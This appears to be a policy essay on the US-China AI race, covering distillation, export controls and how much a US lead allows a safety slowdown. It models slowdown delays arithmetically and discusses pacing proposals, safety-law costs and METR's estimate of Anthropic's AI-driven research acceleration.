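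RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they raise its cost considerably or reduce the quality of the models it produces. This is plausible because, if distillation is worth anything like four times as many chips, a Chinese company that can't buy the chips will put up with great expense and inconvenience to keep distilling. Still, the safeguards can slow a company that keeps trying, as they reportedly slowed Z.ai.

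RAND suggests broader policy tools might be needed. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the US consider placing offending companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and look into sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that both would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale.

Beijing seems unlikely to help. In talks that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry with government encouragement.

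Limits on distillation and limits on compute affect different stages of a model's development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would take effect sooner, because they interfere with the later training that companies use for intermediate releases. Losing rented compute would hurt more when a company trains the large base model for its next flagship. The measures also affect some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers need distillation most, while companies like Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation, which suggests that having such data doesn't always remove the temptation.

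### Do the restrictions defeat themselves?

Some critics think the restrictions make China a stronger competitor. When DeepSeek startled American investors in January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. Allen, who supports controls, agreed that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were new. In a more recent example, Z.ai released a model a quarter the size of its delayed three-trillion-parameter flagship, and says a new design makes it perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

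RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replied that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that American companies constantly pursue them. ChinaTalk adds an argument from Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find better algorithms faster, since the experiments needed to find them take compute. American companies can also adopt whatever the Chinese ones publish. These replies are convincing about efficiency, because a better method helps a company with 16 times as many chips at least as much as it helps the company with fewer.

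The argument about chips is harder to dismiss, because Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia have a reason to make domestic chips work. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's newer technology for linking chips still has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, but that Chinese hardware is catching up on this and other measures.

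It's not clear that export controls drive China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. China would probably pursue self-sufficiency even if the US sold it everything, though perhaps more slowly. For now, Chinese chips are far behind. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

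Distillation may also harm the companies that depend on it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI staff from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported reasons: he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and, in a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make overtaking hard. Liang had worried in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating. On this view, American companies that block distillation would force their rivals to build the skills and infrastructure needed to lead. Blocking it would also leave China less dependent on the American frontier, and so less likely to slow down if the US did.

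ByteDance's experience so far supports only part of this. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was making the company fall behind, but ByteDance can wait because it has other revenue. Smaller developers such as Moonshot may not have that choice. An independent path also does not remove the chip shortage, which IFP estimates would still leave China about a year behind.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The benefits of restrictions, delayed Chinese models and a wider US lead, come soon. The drawbacks would come later, if China developed its own chips and methods sooner than it otherwise would have. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, which criticizes relying on restrictions, accepts that limiting chip sales gives American companies "a handful of years". If AI reaches the dangerous level by about 2028, most of the benefits would come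 before then and most of the drawbacks after. If it takes until the late 2030s, the US could by then face a competitor that no longer needs American chips or models.

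## How much time a lead allows if the US slows down

If the US used up a seven-month lead by slowing down, safety work might gain about seven months. It could gain more, because China would have less American progress to draw on, or less, because no US government is likely to wait until China has caught up.

### The arithmetic of a slowdown

A simple model shows how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and none of the proposals discussed below relies on it. Measure progress in months at the normal pace, so that the US at full speed advances one month per month. Let L be the American lead. Suppose the US slows to a fraction r of its normal pace, and a share d of China's pace depends on the American pace. China then advances (1 − d) + d·r months each month, and every month the gap closes by

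(1 − d) + d·r − r = (1 − d)(1 − r).

China draws level after L / [(1 − d)(1 − r)] months. Each month of the slowdown puts the US 1 − r months behind where it would otherwise have been, so by the time China draws level the total delay is

(1 − r) × L / [(1 − d)(1 − r)] = L / (1 − d).

The delay that a lead allows doesn't depend on r, the severity of the slowdown. A seven-month lead allows a delay of seven months if China's pace doesn't depend on the US at all, and 14 months if half of it does.

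| US pace during the slowdown | Share of China's pace that depends on the US | China draws level after | US progress in that time | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | None | 7 months | 0 months | 7 months |
| Stopped | Half | 14 months | 0 months | 14 months |
| Half | None | 14 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Half | 28 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | Half | 56 months | 42 months | 14 months |

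The total is the same if the US changes its pace along the way, so the US could use its lead immediately or save it for the months just before the dangerous level. Suppose the US would reach that level in 12 months at its normal pace. If it halved its pace, and half of China's pace depended on the US pace, the US would reach the level in 24 months instead, with one month of its lead remaining.

If the US keeps a margin of m months, the delay falls to (L − m)/(1 − d). With a seven-month lead, a three-month margin reduces the delay from seven months to four if d is zero, or from 14 to eight if d is 0.5. Amodei's limit, that democracies can slow down only by the amount they are ahead, is the case in which both d and m are zero.

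Nobody has settled on a value for m. When people in Washington told Qian that the US should get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably, Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If he means that the US can't spare any of those months, m equals L and the lead allows no slowdown.

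### How far China would slow down too

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely after American companies. If a slowdown removed all the benefit of following, China would have to close that whole gap on its own. A seven-month lead would then produce a delay of about 13.5 months, which implies that d is just under one half.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because so much Chinese progress depends on drafting. A six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time also make d one half. The proposal doesn't explain the one-year estimate, so the agreement slightly supports ChinaTalk's figure but doesn't confirm it.

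Both estimates may overstate how much time the US would gain early in a slowdown. If American companies stopped tomorrow, their best models would still be seven months ahead of China's. Chinese developers could go on copying those models and would keep everything they had already learned, so China might hardly slow down until it had nearly caught up and had little left to copy.

Suppose China covers the first four months of the gap at full speed and the last three at half speed. It would draw level after ten months, which is less than 14 but more than seven. To keep a three-month lead, the US would have to end its slowdown just as China's progress began to slow, and would gain only four months. About ten months is a reasonable central estimate if the US uses up its entire lead, but a government that wants to stay ahead should plan on four or five.

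The dependence also varies by field and seems greatest in coding by AI agents. ChinaTalk reports that a MiniMax campaign focused on such coding accounted for about 13 million exchanges, most of the total in Anthropic's first count of distillation. A slowdown would therefore probably hold back Chinese models more in coding than in other fields, and so help delay recursive self-improvement in China.

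This affects which restrictions on China would make a slowdown easier. If the US blocked drafting completely, its lead would rise from seven months towards 13.5, but d would fall to zero, so in the model the total available delay would not change. Blocking drafting would still help, because the US could rely on a lead it already had instead of a prediction that China will struggle later. With a three-month margin, blocking drafting would raise the available delay from about eight months to ten and a half. Restricting China's compute has a larger effect, because it increases the gap that China would have to close without American help.

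### Ways of slowing down

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes three ways to pace AI development. The government could limit inputs such as compute, require companies to meet safety standards before they continue, or cap how much progress they make in a given period. He thinks pacing can last only if it combines all three in sequence. He also expects a frightened government to use a crude method, such as shutting down a company or banning new models, if nobody prepares a workable one.

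Most of the detailed proposals start with compute. ChinaTalk expects that limiting the compute or the AI assistance available for research would use up "a chunk of the US lead" but not all of it. Each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so a company can give up a large share of its compute and fall back relatively little. By the conversion used earlier, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. A tenfold cut would shorten it by about 11 months, nearly all of the 13 that the American advantage in compute provides.

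After a one-off cut like this, much of the old pace of progress would return if compute grew as fast as before, though companies would have fewer chips for experiments. To keep AI development at half speed, the government would need to restrain the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its evidence includes the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate. That supports the link between compute and capability, but finished models can't show how quickly researchers with less compute would discover new algorithms.

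The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would still earn money from their existing models. Since regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could use.

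Because safety experiments would be published, companies might keep their most advanced methods out of them, which would make the research less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%. Even when it models the full 25%, it assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. The rule could also help China in one respect, because companies with more compute for customers could sell more access to their models, and some buyers would distill them. But the models on sale would improve more slowly.

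The simplest version of this rule would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until the government can enforce something more flexible. Companies might generate training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

An alternative from the same group would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's modelling suggests that, compared with the compute rule, this would allow faster progress while models are weaker and slow progress more once they are stronger, when the group thinks delay is most valuable. The alternative would also affect development most if recursive self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

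In November, Amodei proposed a shorter version of this idea, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that a wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, from a model whose assumptions about self-improvement nobody can yet test.

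If Lifland is right, even the longer delay would fit within a seven-month lead. It would use up three and a half to five months if China didn't slow down at all, and about half as much if half of China's pace depended on the US. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a single training run, while its other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. A long delay to one stage of development can therefore use up very little of the lead.

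The AI Futures Project also considered limiting risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the government might, for example, require each company to keep the chance of its activities causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. This would reward companies for using safer methods, not only for slowing down. In August the group called this its best guess at an ideal system, but worried that companies would press the assessors to play down risks and that a hostile government could use the system to punish particular companies. By December it had published an argument against using such a system yet. The compute rule is cruder, but an auditor can count chips far more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

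Leicht still considers input limits fairly easy to game. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside the companies, protecting whistleblowers and measuring capabilities regularly, so that the government can raise the required shares if progress remains too fast. The compute rule would then partly limit the speed of progress, much like the combination Leicht recommends.

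### Longer holds before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them to the public. Capabilities inside the companies would keep growing, so this is not pacing, but Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

Suppose American companies release their models immediately and China is seven months behind, and the companies then start holding each model for six months before release. If Chinese progress depended entirely on copying the newest public models, China would end up 13 months behind the companies' best internal models and still seven months behind their best public ones. If the delay slowed China by only two months, it would be nine months behind the internal models but three months behind the public ones. American companies already hold some models back, so the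 effect of any additional delay would depend on what China can still learn from older models.

ChinaTalk concludes that longer holds would probably maintain the true gap and might widen it. It expects American companies to lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors. The holds would give outsiders time to test models and prepare defences against their misuse. They would do less to reduce the risk that an internal model causes harm or speeds up development of its successor, unless the company also restricts its own use of the model during testing.

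The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would do almost the opposite. The public would often have access to a model before the company could use it for AI research. The group thinks this would help society respond, but it would also give Chinese developers earlier access. A government could instead hold a model back from both customers and AI research while testing it, though this would hurt the company more.

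Holding models back for longer also creates a political problem. Estimates based on release dates might show China catching up even as it fell further behind the best internal models. Qian argues that fear of China already persists whatever the benchmarks show. A policy that made the US look worse on those benchmarks would be hard to defend unless officials could show that stronger models existed, without helping anyone copy them.

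### What would shorten the time

The result that the severity of the slowdown doesn't matter assumes that both countries normally progress at the same speed. If China progresses at s times the normal US speed, regardless of what the US does, the delay becomes (1 − r)L/(s − r). The table uses a seven-month lead.

| China's normal speed relative to the US | US stops | US slows to half speed | US slows to three-quarters speed |
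|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 5.6 months | 4.7 months | 3.5 months |
| The same | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 25% slower | 9.3 months | 14 months | China never draws level |

If China advances faster than the US, the US lead runs out even without an American slowdown, and a gentle slowdown gains the least time. If China advances more slowly than the US can at full pace, the US can slow to match and keep its lead for as long as that remains true. This is a strong reason to restrict Chinese compute before slowing down. The Business Times reports that computing capacity inside China could not replace what Moonshot would lose without access to chips abroad. But if controls fail and Chinese companies gain access to many more American chips during a slowdown, the US could end up in the top row of the table.

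China could also narrow the lead by pooling the chips it already has. In a 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project put China's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15% and assumed that China would pool two-thirds of this in one national project. The leading American project would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute. By the earlier conversion, that is a lead of two or three months. More recent estimates show a larger American advantage, so pooling would not erase all of it. But an announced US slowdown might persuade Beijing to pool its chips.

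Other Chinese strengths would matter less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but Qian notes that it can't use that power for AI without chips and memory. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. The AI Futures Project argues that even a large talent advantage would have limited effect, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, increasing the number of top researchers a thousandfold speeds up progress only about 25-fold.

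Hidden Chinese progress is a more serious danger. Chinese companies now tend to release their models quickly, but a US slowdown might give Beijing a reason to keep a strong one secret. If the US believed it was seven months ahead but was really only four, a four-month slowdown would leave it level with China instead of three months ahead.

The AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This would work only if the US noticed in time and could restart quickly. If that took three months, a US that had stopped completely could lose another three months of its lead while it prepared. If it had only slowed to half speed, and half of China's pace depended on the US, it would lose about three weeks. A milder slowdown therefore needs a smaller margin, even though it gains the same total delay when both countries normally move at the same speed.

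Theft could erase a lead much faster. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so a race to build superhuman AI could give China the same systems almost immediately. If companies slowed down while rapidly improving their security, they might have a larger lead when those systems arrived. This is one of the better arguments for starting the slowdown early, since a lead that China can steal gives the US little extra time.

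Slowing down early would use up some of the US lead while models are less dangerous. The AI Futures Project's members agree on slowing aggressively once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow aggressively now. They all support trying a moderate slowdown immediately, partly so that officials and companies can practise. This approach makes sense because a short trial would use up little of the lead and would reveal problems before a mistake had serious consequences.

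### Ordinary safety rules

Most AI safety laws would slow development far less than any of these proposals would. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, examined California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill in late 2025. The three measures mainly called for the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic capabilities and report dangerous results to the government.

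He began with the budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed that a company would pay about $25 million to do similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delays would raise the added cost to around 1%. He allowed another 1% for rules that activists might seek next, such as independent audits and ways to verify the location of chips.

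On his figures, safety rules would reduce a tenfold American compute advantage to about 9.8 times, which shortens the US lead by about three days under the earlier conversion. He also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. A single rule that raised training costs by 10% would shorten the lead by about two weeks, and ten of them would shorten it by around four and a half months. Individual safety laws therefore have little effect on the lead, but a government that wants to preserve it should still keep track of their combined effect.

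An estimate measured in compute can also leave out time lost to waiting. If a law required two months of testing before a company could continue development, the company would lose up to two months even if the tests used almost no compute. The laws Alexander examined mostly require disclosure and testing, so this objection applies more to future rules that would let regulators stop a training run.

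Alexander compared these losses with an IFP estimate that allowing large sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the American compute advantage from 10–30 times to about two times. By the same conversion, a fall from ten times to two would shorten the lead by roughly seven and a half months, around 80 times the loss from his 2%. He found it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for the sake of the race while supporting such sales. Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but on these figures that benefit would have to be very large to justify the lost time.

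He also argued that safety rules might help the US stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. None of these benefits is certain, but the direct cost is so small that any one of them could outweigh it. His conclusion could change if much stronger rules arrived around the time China solved its chip shortage, which he expected in the 2030s.

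Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists factors that would determine whether a rule slows the US more than China. A rule slows the US little if leading companies already comply with it, but then it also adds little safety. A rule shrinks the American lead less if the US can make foreign developers follow it, or if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Some rules, such as limits on publishing research or sharing models, could slow foreign developers more than American ones.

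Whether a smaller lead would be dangerous depends on how far behind China is, how committed China is to building frontier AI, and how well the US and its allies restrict China's compute. It also depends on how much safer American companies are than Chinese ones, which Stein-Perlman guessed was "a lot". He added that the US might repeal a rule if it saw its lead disappearing, and that using up the lead now could leave less for stronger rules later. These factors matter much more for pacing than for the laws Alexander examined.

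Stein-Perlman hoped others could answer two questions he thought particularly important: whether the US can apply its rules abroad, and whether an American company could escape them by moving. A company that moved to Canada, for example, would still need enormous data centres, and one reply to his post suggested that Canada might adopt similar rules if the US pressed for them. China seems much less likely to accept American rules. To get China to follow burdensome ones, the US would therefore have to rely mainly on China's dependence on American models and chips.

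He guessed that the US should avoid slowing its leading companies much, and should instead hold back foreign developers and adopt safety rules that don't affect speed. He said he would reconsider if foreign companies turned out to be further behind than he believed, or if leading American companies turned out to be less safe relative to them. The estimates that China would be about a year behind without drafting give some support to the first possibility, suggesting that the US could slow down moderately and keep its lead if it also limits China's compute and protects its own models from theft.

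## How building the lead can shorten the time available

The United States can widen its lead by slowing Chinese developers down or by speeding up its own, and some people want both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". As the earlier illustration showed, only slowing Chinese developers adds to the time available.

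### Two routes to a wider lead

Suppose American developers would reach the dangerous level in 36 months at their normal pace, China is seven months behind, and half of China's pace depends on the American pace. These figures are illustrative, though the last two are close to the estimates for the end of 2026. By the formula for the delay a lead allows, the US could delay its arrival by up to 14 months, to month 50, without China getting there first.

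Now suppose the US speeds up to 1.2 times its normal pace and China to 1.1 times. The US arrives in month 30, after making 36 months of normal progress, and China has made 33 by then. The American lead grows from seven to ten months of normal progress, and the possible delay grows from 14 months to 20. But the latest the US can arrive is still month 50, because the delay now starts in month 30 instead of month 36.

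The speed of US progress doesn't change this limit. China needs 43 months of normal progress to reach the dangerous level. However fast the US makes its own 36 months of progress, China gains half as much, or 18 months, by drafting. Chinese developers have to make the other 25 months of progress themselves, which takes 50 months at half the normal pace.

A policy can change the limit only by changing how fast China can progress without American help. If export controls cut that pace by a tenth, the same 25 months of progress would take China about 56 months. The table compares several policies, with the lead measured in months of normal progress.

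| Policy | US arrives without slowing | Lead at that point | US arrives if it uses half the possible delay | US arrives if it uses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 36 | 7 months | Month 43 | Month 50 |
| US speeds up by a factor of 1.2 | Month 30 | 10 months | Month 40 | Month 50 |
| China's independent pace falls by a tenth | Month 36 | 8.8 months | Month 45.8 | Month 55.6 |
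| Both of these | Month 30 | 11.5 months | Month 42.8 | Month 55.6 |
| US speeds up, and China's independent pace rises by a tenth | Month 30 | 8.5 months | Month 37.7 | Month 45.5 |

Speeding up US progress never allows more time than doing nothing, and it allows less unless the US uses all of the possible delay. On a capability index, it would still look like a bigger success than slowing China, because it puts the US ten months of normal progress ahead instead of 8.8. Doing both gives the widest lead. But if the US then uses half the possible delay, it reaches the dangerous level in about month 43, the same as if it had done neither, because the acceleration uses up the time that the controls gained.

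A country that accelerates therefore has to be more willing to slow down later. If the US doesn't accelerate, it can put off its arrival until month 43 by using half of the possible delay. If it does, it has to use 13 of the 20 possible months of delay, or about two-thirds, to arrive that late. That might well be harder for a government that sped up because it feared China.

These figures may also make acceleration look better than it is. They are based on the assumption that China loses as much help when the US slows down as it gained when the US sped up. If China could keep up its normal pace during the American slowdown by copying existing models, it would reach the dangerous level in month 43 without the earlier acceleration and in month 40 with it. Acceleration would then leave three fewer months for safety work, even if the US used its whole lead.

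The last row of the table shows what could happen if China responded by trying harder. If it raised its independent pace by a tenth, the limit would move from month 50 to about month 45. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe such responses as a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more itself. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so it may have plenty of room to increase its effort. Export controls can also encourage China to make its own chips, so the table may overstate their effect.

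Acceleration does allow more time with stronger models, as its supporters claim. If the US stopped just short of the dangerous level and used its whole lead, it could spend 20 months there instead of 14, but it would have six fewer months for research on weaker models.

It can be hard to slow China without also speeding up the US. When advanced chips are scarce, American companies may buy the ones that Nvidia can't sell to China. Export controls would then hold China back, but they would also bring AI to a dangerous level a little sooner.

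### How quickly American advances spread

In the illustration, China gains half a month of progress from each month of American progress. Arbel and Tokson claim more generally that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems, and vice versa. Their main example is o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that more computation before answering would improve results, but didn't know whether the approach would work at scale. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but other companies now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

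The example shows how quickly a Chinese company can follow an American one, but not how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1, because it may already have been working on the idea. American companies also learn from Chinese ones. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson point out that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They expect AI to spread faster, through papers, access to models and the hiring of researchers. But some of the American advantage in AI comes from data centres and chips, which China can't copy from published papers.

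This suggests that building data centres would help China less than making discoveries would. Keeping advances secret would help the US widen its lead by speeding up, but even if none of the benefit reached China, speeding up would not add time. In the illustration, if China's pace didn't depend on the US at all, the latest the US could arrive would be month 43, however fast it went.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

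The best public evidence of how fast an American frontier company is moving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The nonprofit's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including test scores, training compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

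METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

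The result depends partly on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests. Either way, Anthropic's result doesn't show that the entire American frontier is moving twice as fast.

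METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

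Todd's earlier analysis, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was more sceptical. Todd suggested several possible explanations, including an unusually large increase in training compute and Anthropic catching up after falling behind on the index. He doubted that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress. METR's estimate is lower than a tripling, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

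Measures of individual productivity are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less, because some work still has to wait for experiments and training runs.

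METR's result also has weaknesses that outsiders can't resolve. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate improvement on other work. Progress in the comparison period might also have been unusually slow. But METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for this result, since thezvi writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

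Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company made the redactions because the information was commercially sensitive and publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even without those details, the published conclusion might help competitors a little because, as with o1, they now have evidence that an approach works, in this case using AI heavily in AI research.

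A comparison of public models may miss much of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, the models behind METR's findings include three that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. If Chinese developers have made no similar hidden progress, the American lead may be growing inside companies, and the time left for safety work shrinking, before public comparisons show either change.

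In the illustration, if the entire American frontier moved at twice its normal pace, it would reach the dangerous level in month 18 instead of month 36. If the US then used half of the possible delay, it would arrive in month 34 instead of month 43. At 1.4 times the normal pace, these dates would be about month 26 and month 38. The latest possible arrival would be month 50 in every case, because that limit depends on China.

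### Trying to pull ahead through self-improvement

Some people think recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a permanent one. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the argument, once AI systems do most of the research needed to build better AI, the rate of progress depends on the quality of the systems a developer already has. The developer with the best systems then improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid version of this process a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

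This gives the country in front a strong reason to hurry. But its lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose China follows the same accelerating path as the US, seven months behind. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, China would be about eight points behind. If both countries then moved twice as fast, China would be about 16 points behind, but still seven months. The US might gain a greater military advantage, but it would have no more time to test its models before China had equally capable ones.

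An advantage in chips is worth fewer months when AI advances faster. If both countries took half as long to achieve the same improvement, the 13 months that IFP attributes to American compute would shrink to about six and a half. For the US to gain a longer lead, its research would have to speed up more than China's. That could happen, since more compute can run more AI systems to do research, but having the first self-improving system doesn't guarantee it.

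Arbel and Tokson doubt the process would keep accelerating for long. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and think competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. The finding makes further acceleration over the next year more plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether the resulting lead would last.

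If a lead of a few months could become permanent, the US would have a stronger reason to accelerate despite the danger. If China could soon catch up, the US would have taken that risk for a temporary advantage. In both cases, accelerating would leave the US less time to learn how to control the systems before they became dangerous.

### How much of the speed is due to China

Ending the race could give everyone a lot more time if the US is moving fast mainly because it fears China, but would gain much less time if American companies would move almost as fast anyway.

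US officials talk as if competition with China were the reason to develop AI quickly. Arbel and Tokson note that the White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made dominance in AI its main goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to put AI into various systems, arguing that "speed wins". According to Rendall and colleagues, in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would directly speed up American development, but only if someone acted on the recommendation.

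Public support for data centres and power plants could also shorten the time available, though less visibly. Even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, accept that a lasting lead may depend on data centres, power generation and chip design. Such support would give American companies more compute, but only a very large amount would change the timeline much. If it gave them a quarter more compute than they would otherwise have had, they would reach any given level of capability about one month sooner, using the earlier conversion. Some of this support would exist even without competition from China, because governments want the jobs and tax revenue that data centres can bring.

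Competition between American companies would continue regardless of the US lead over China. Models now rarely stay at the top of Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, so a leading company that paused for six months would usually fall behind an American competitor before a Chinese one caught up. OpenAI took the lead over Google by using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google had published.

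American companies also want to pull ahead of one another through AI self-improvement. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic claimed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Others make much the same argument about countries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Each company would have a reason to automate its research even if China had no AI industry.

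Commercial success also funds faster progress. Rendall and colleagues note that improving AI attracts more investment in AI companies and in better and more plentiful hardware. That investment can produce better models even without a foreign competitor. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, according to ETV Bharat, so it has investors to impress as well as customers. American companies already spend about four times as much on AI chips as Chinese companies do. They would hardly need to spend so much just to stay ahead of China, so the spending probably has more to do with customers and American competitors.

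Recent accelerations also appear to have causes other than competition with China. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. OpenAI released o1 before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors in January 2025, so R1 can't have caused the original breakthrough in reasoning models. METR attributes most of Anthropic's more recent acceleration to AI tools, which the company would want to use whoever its competitors were.

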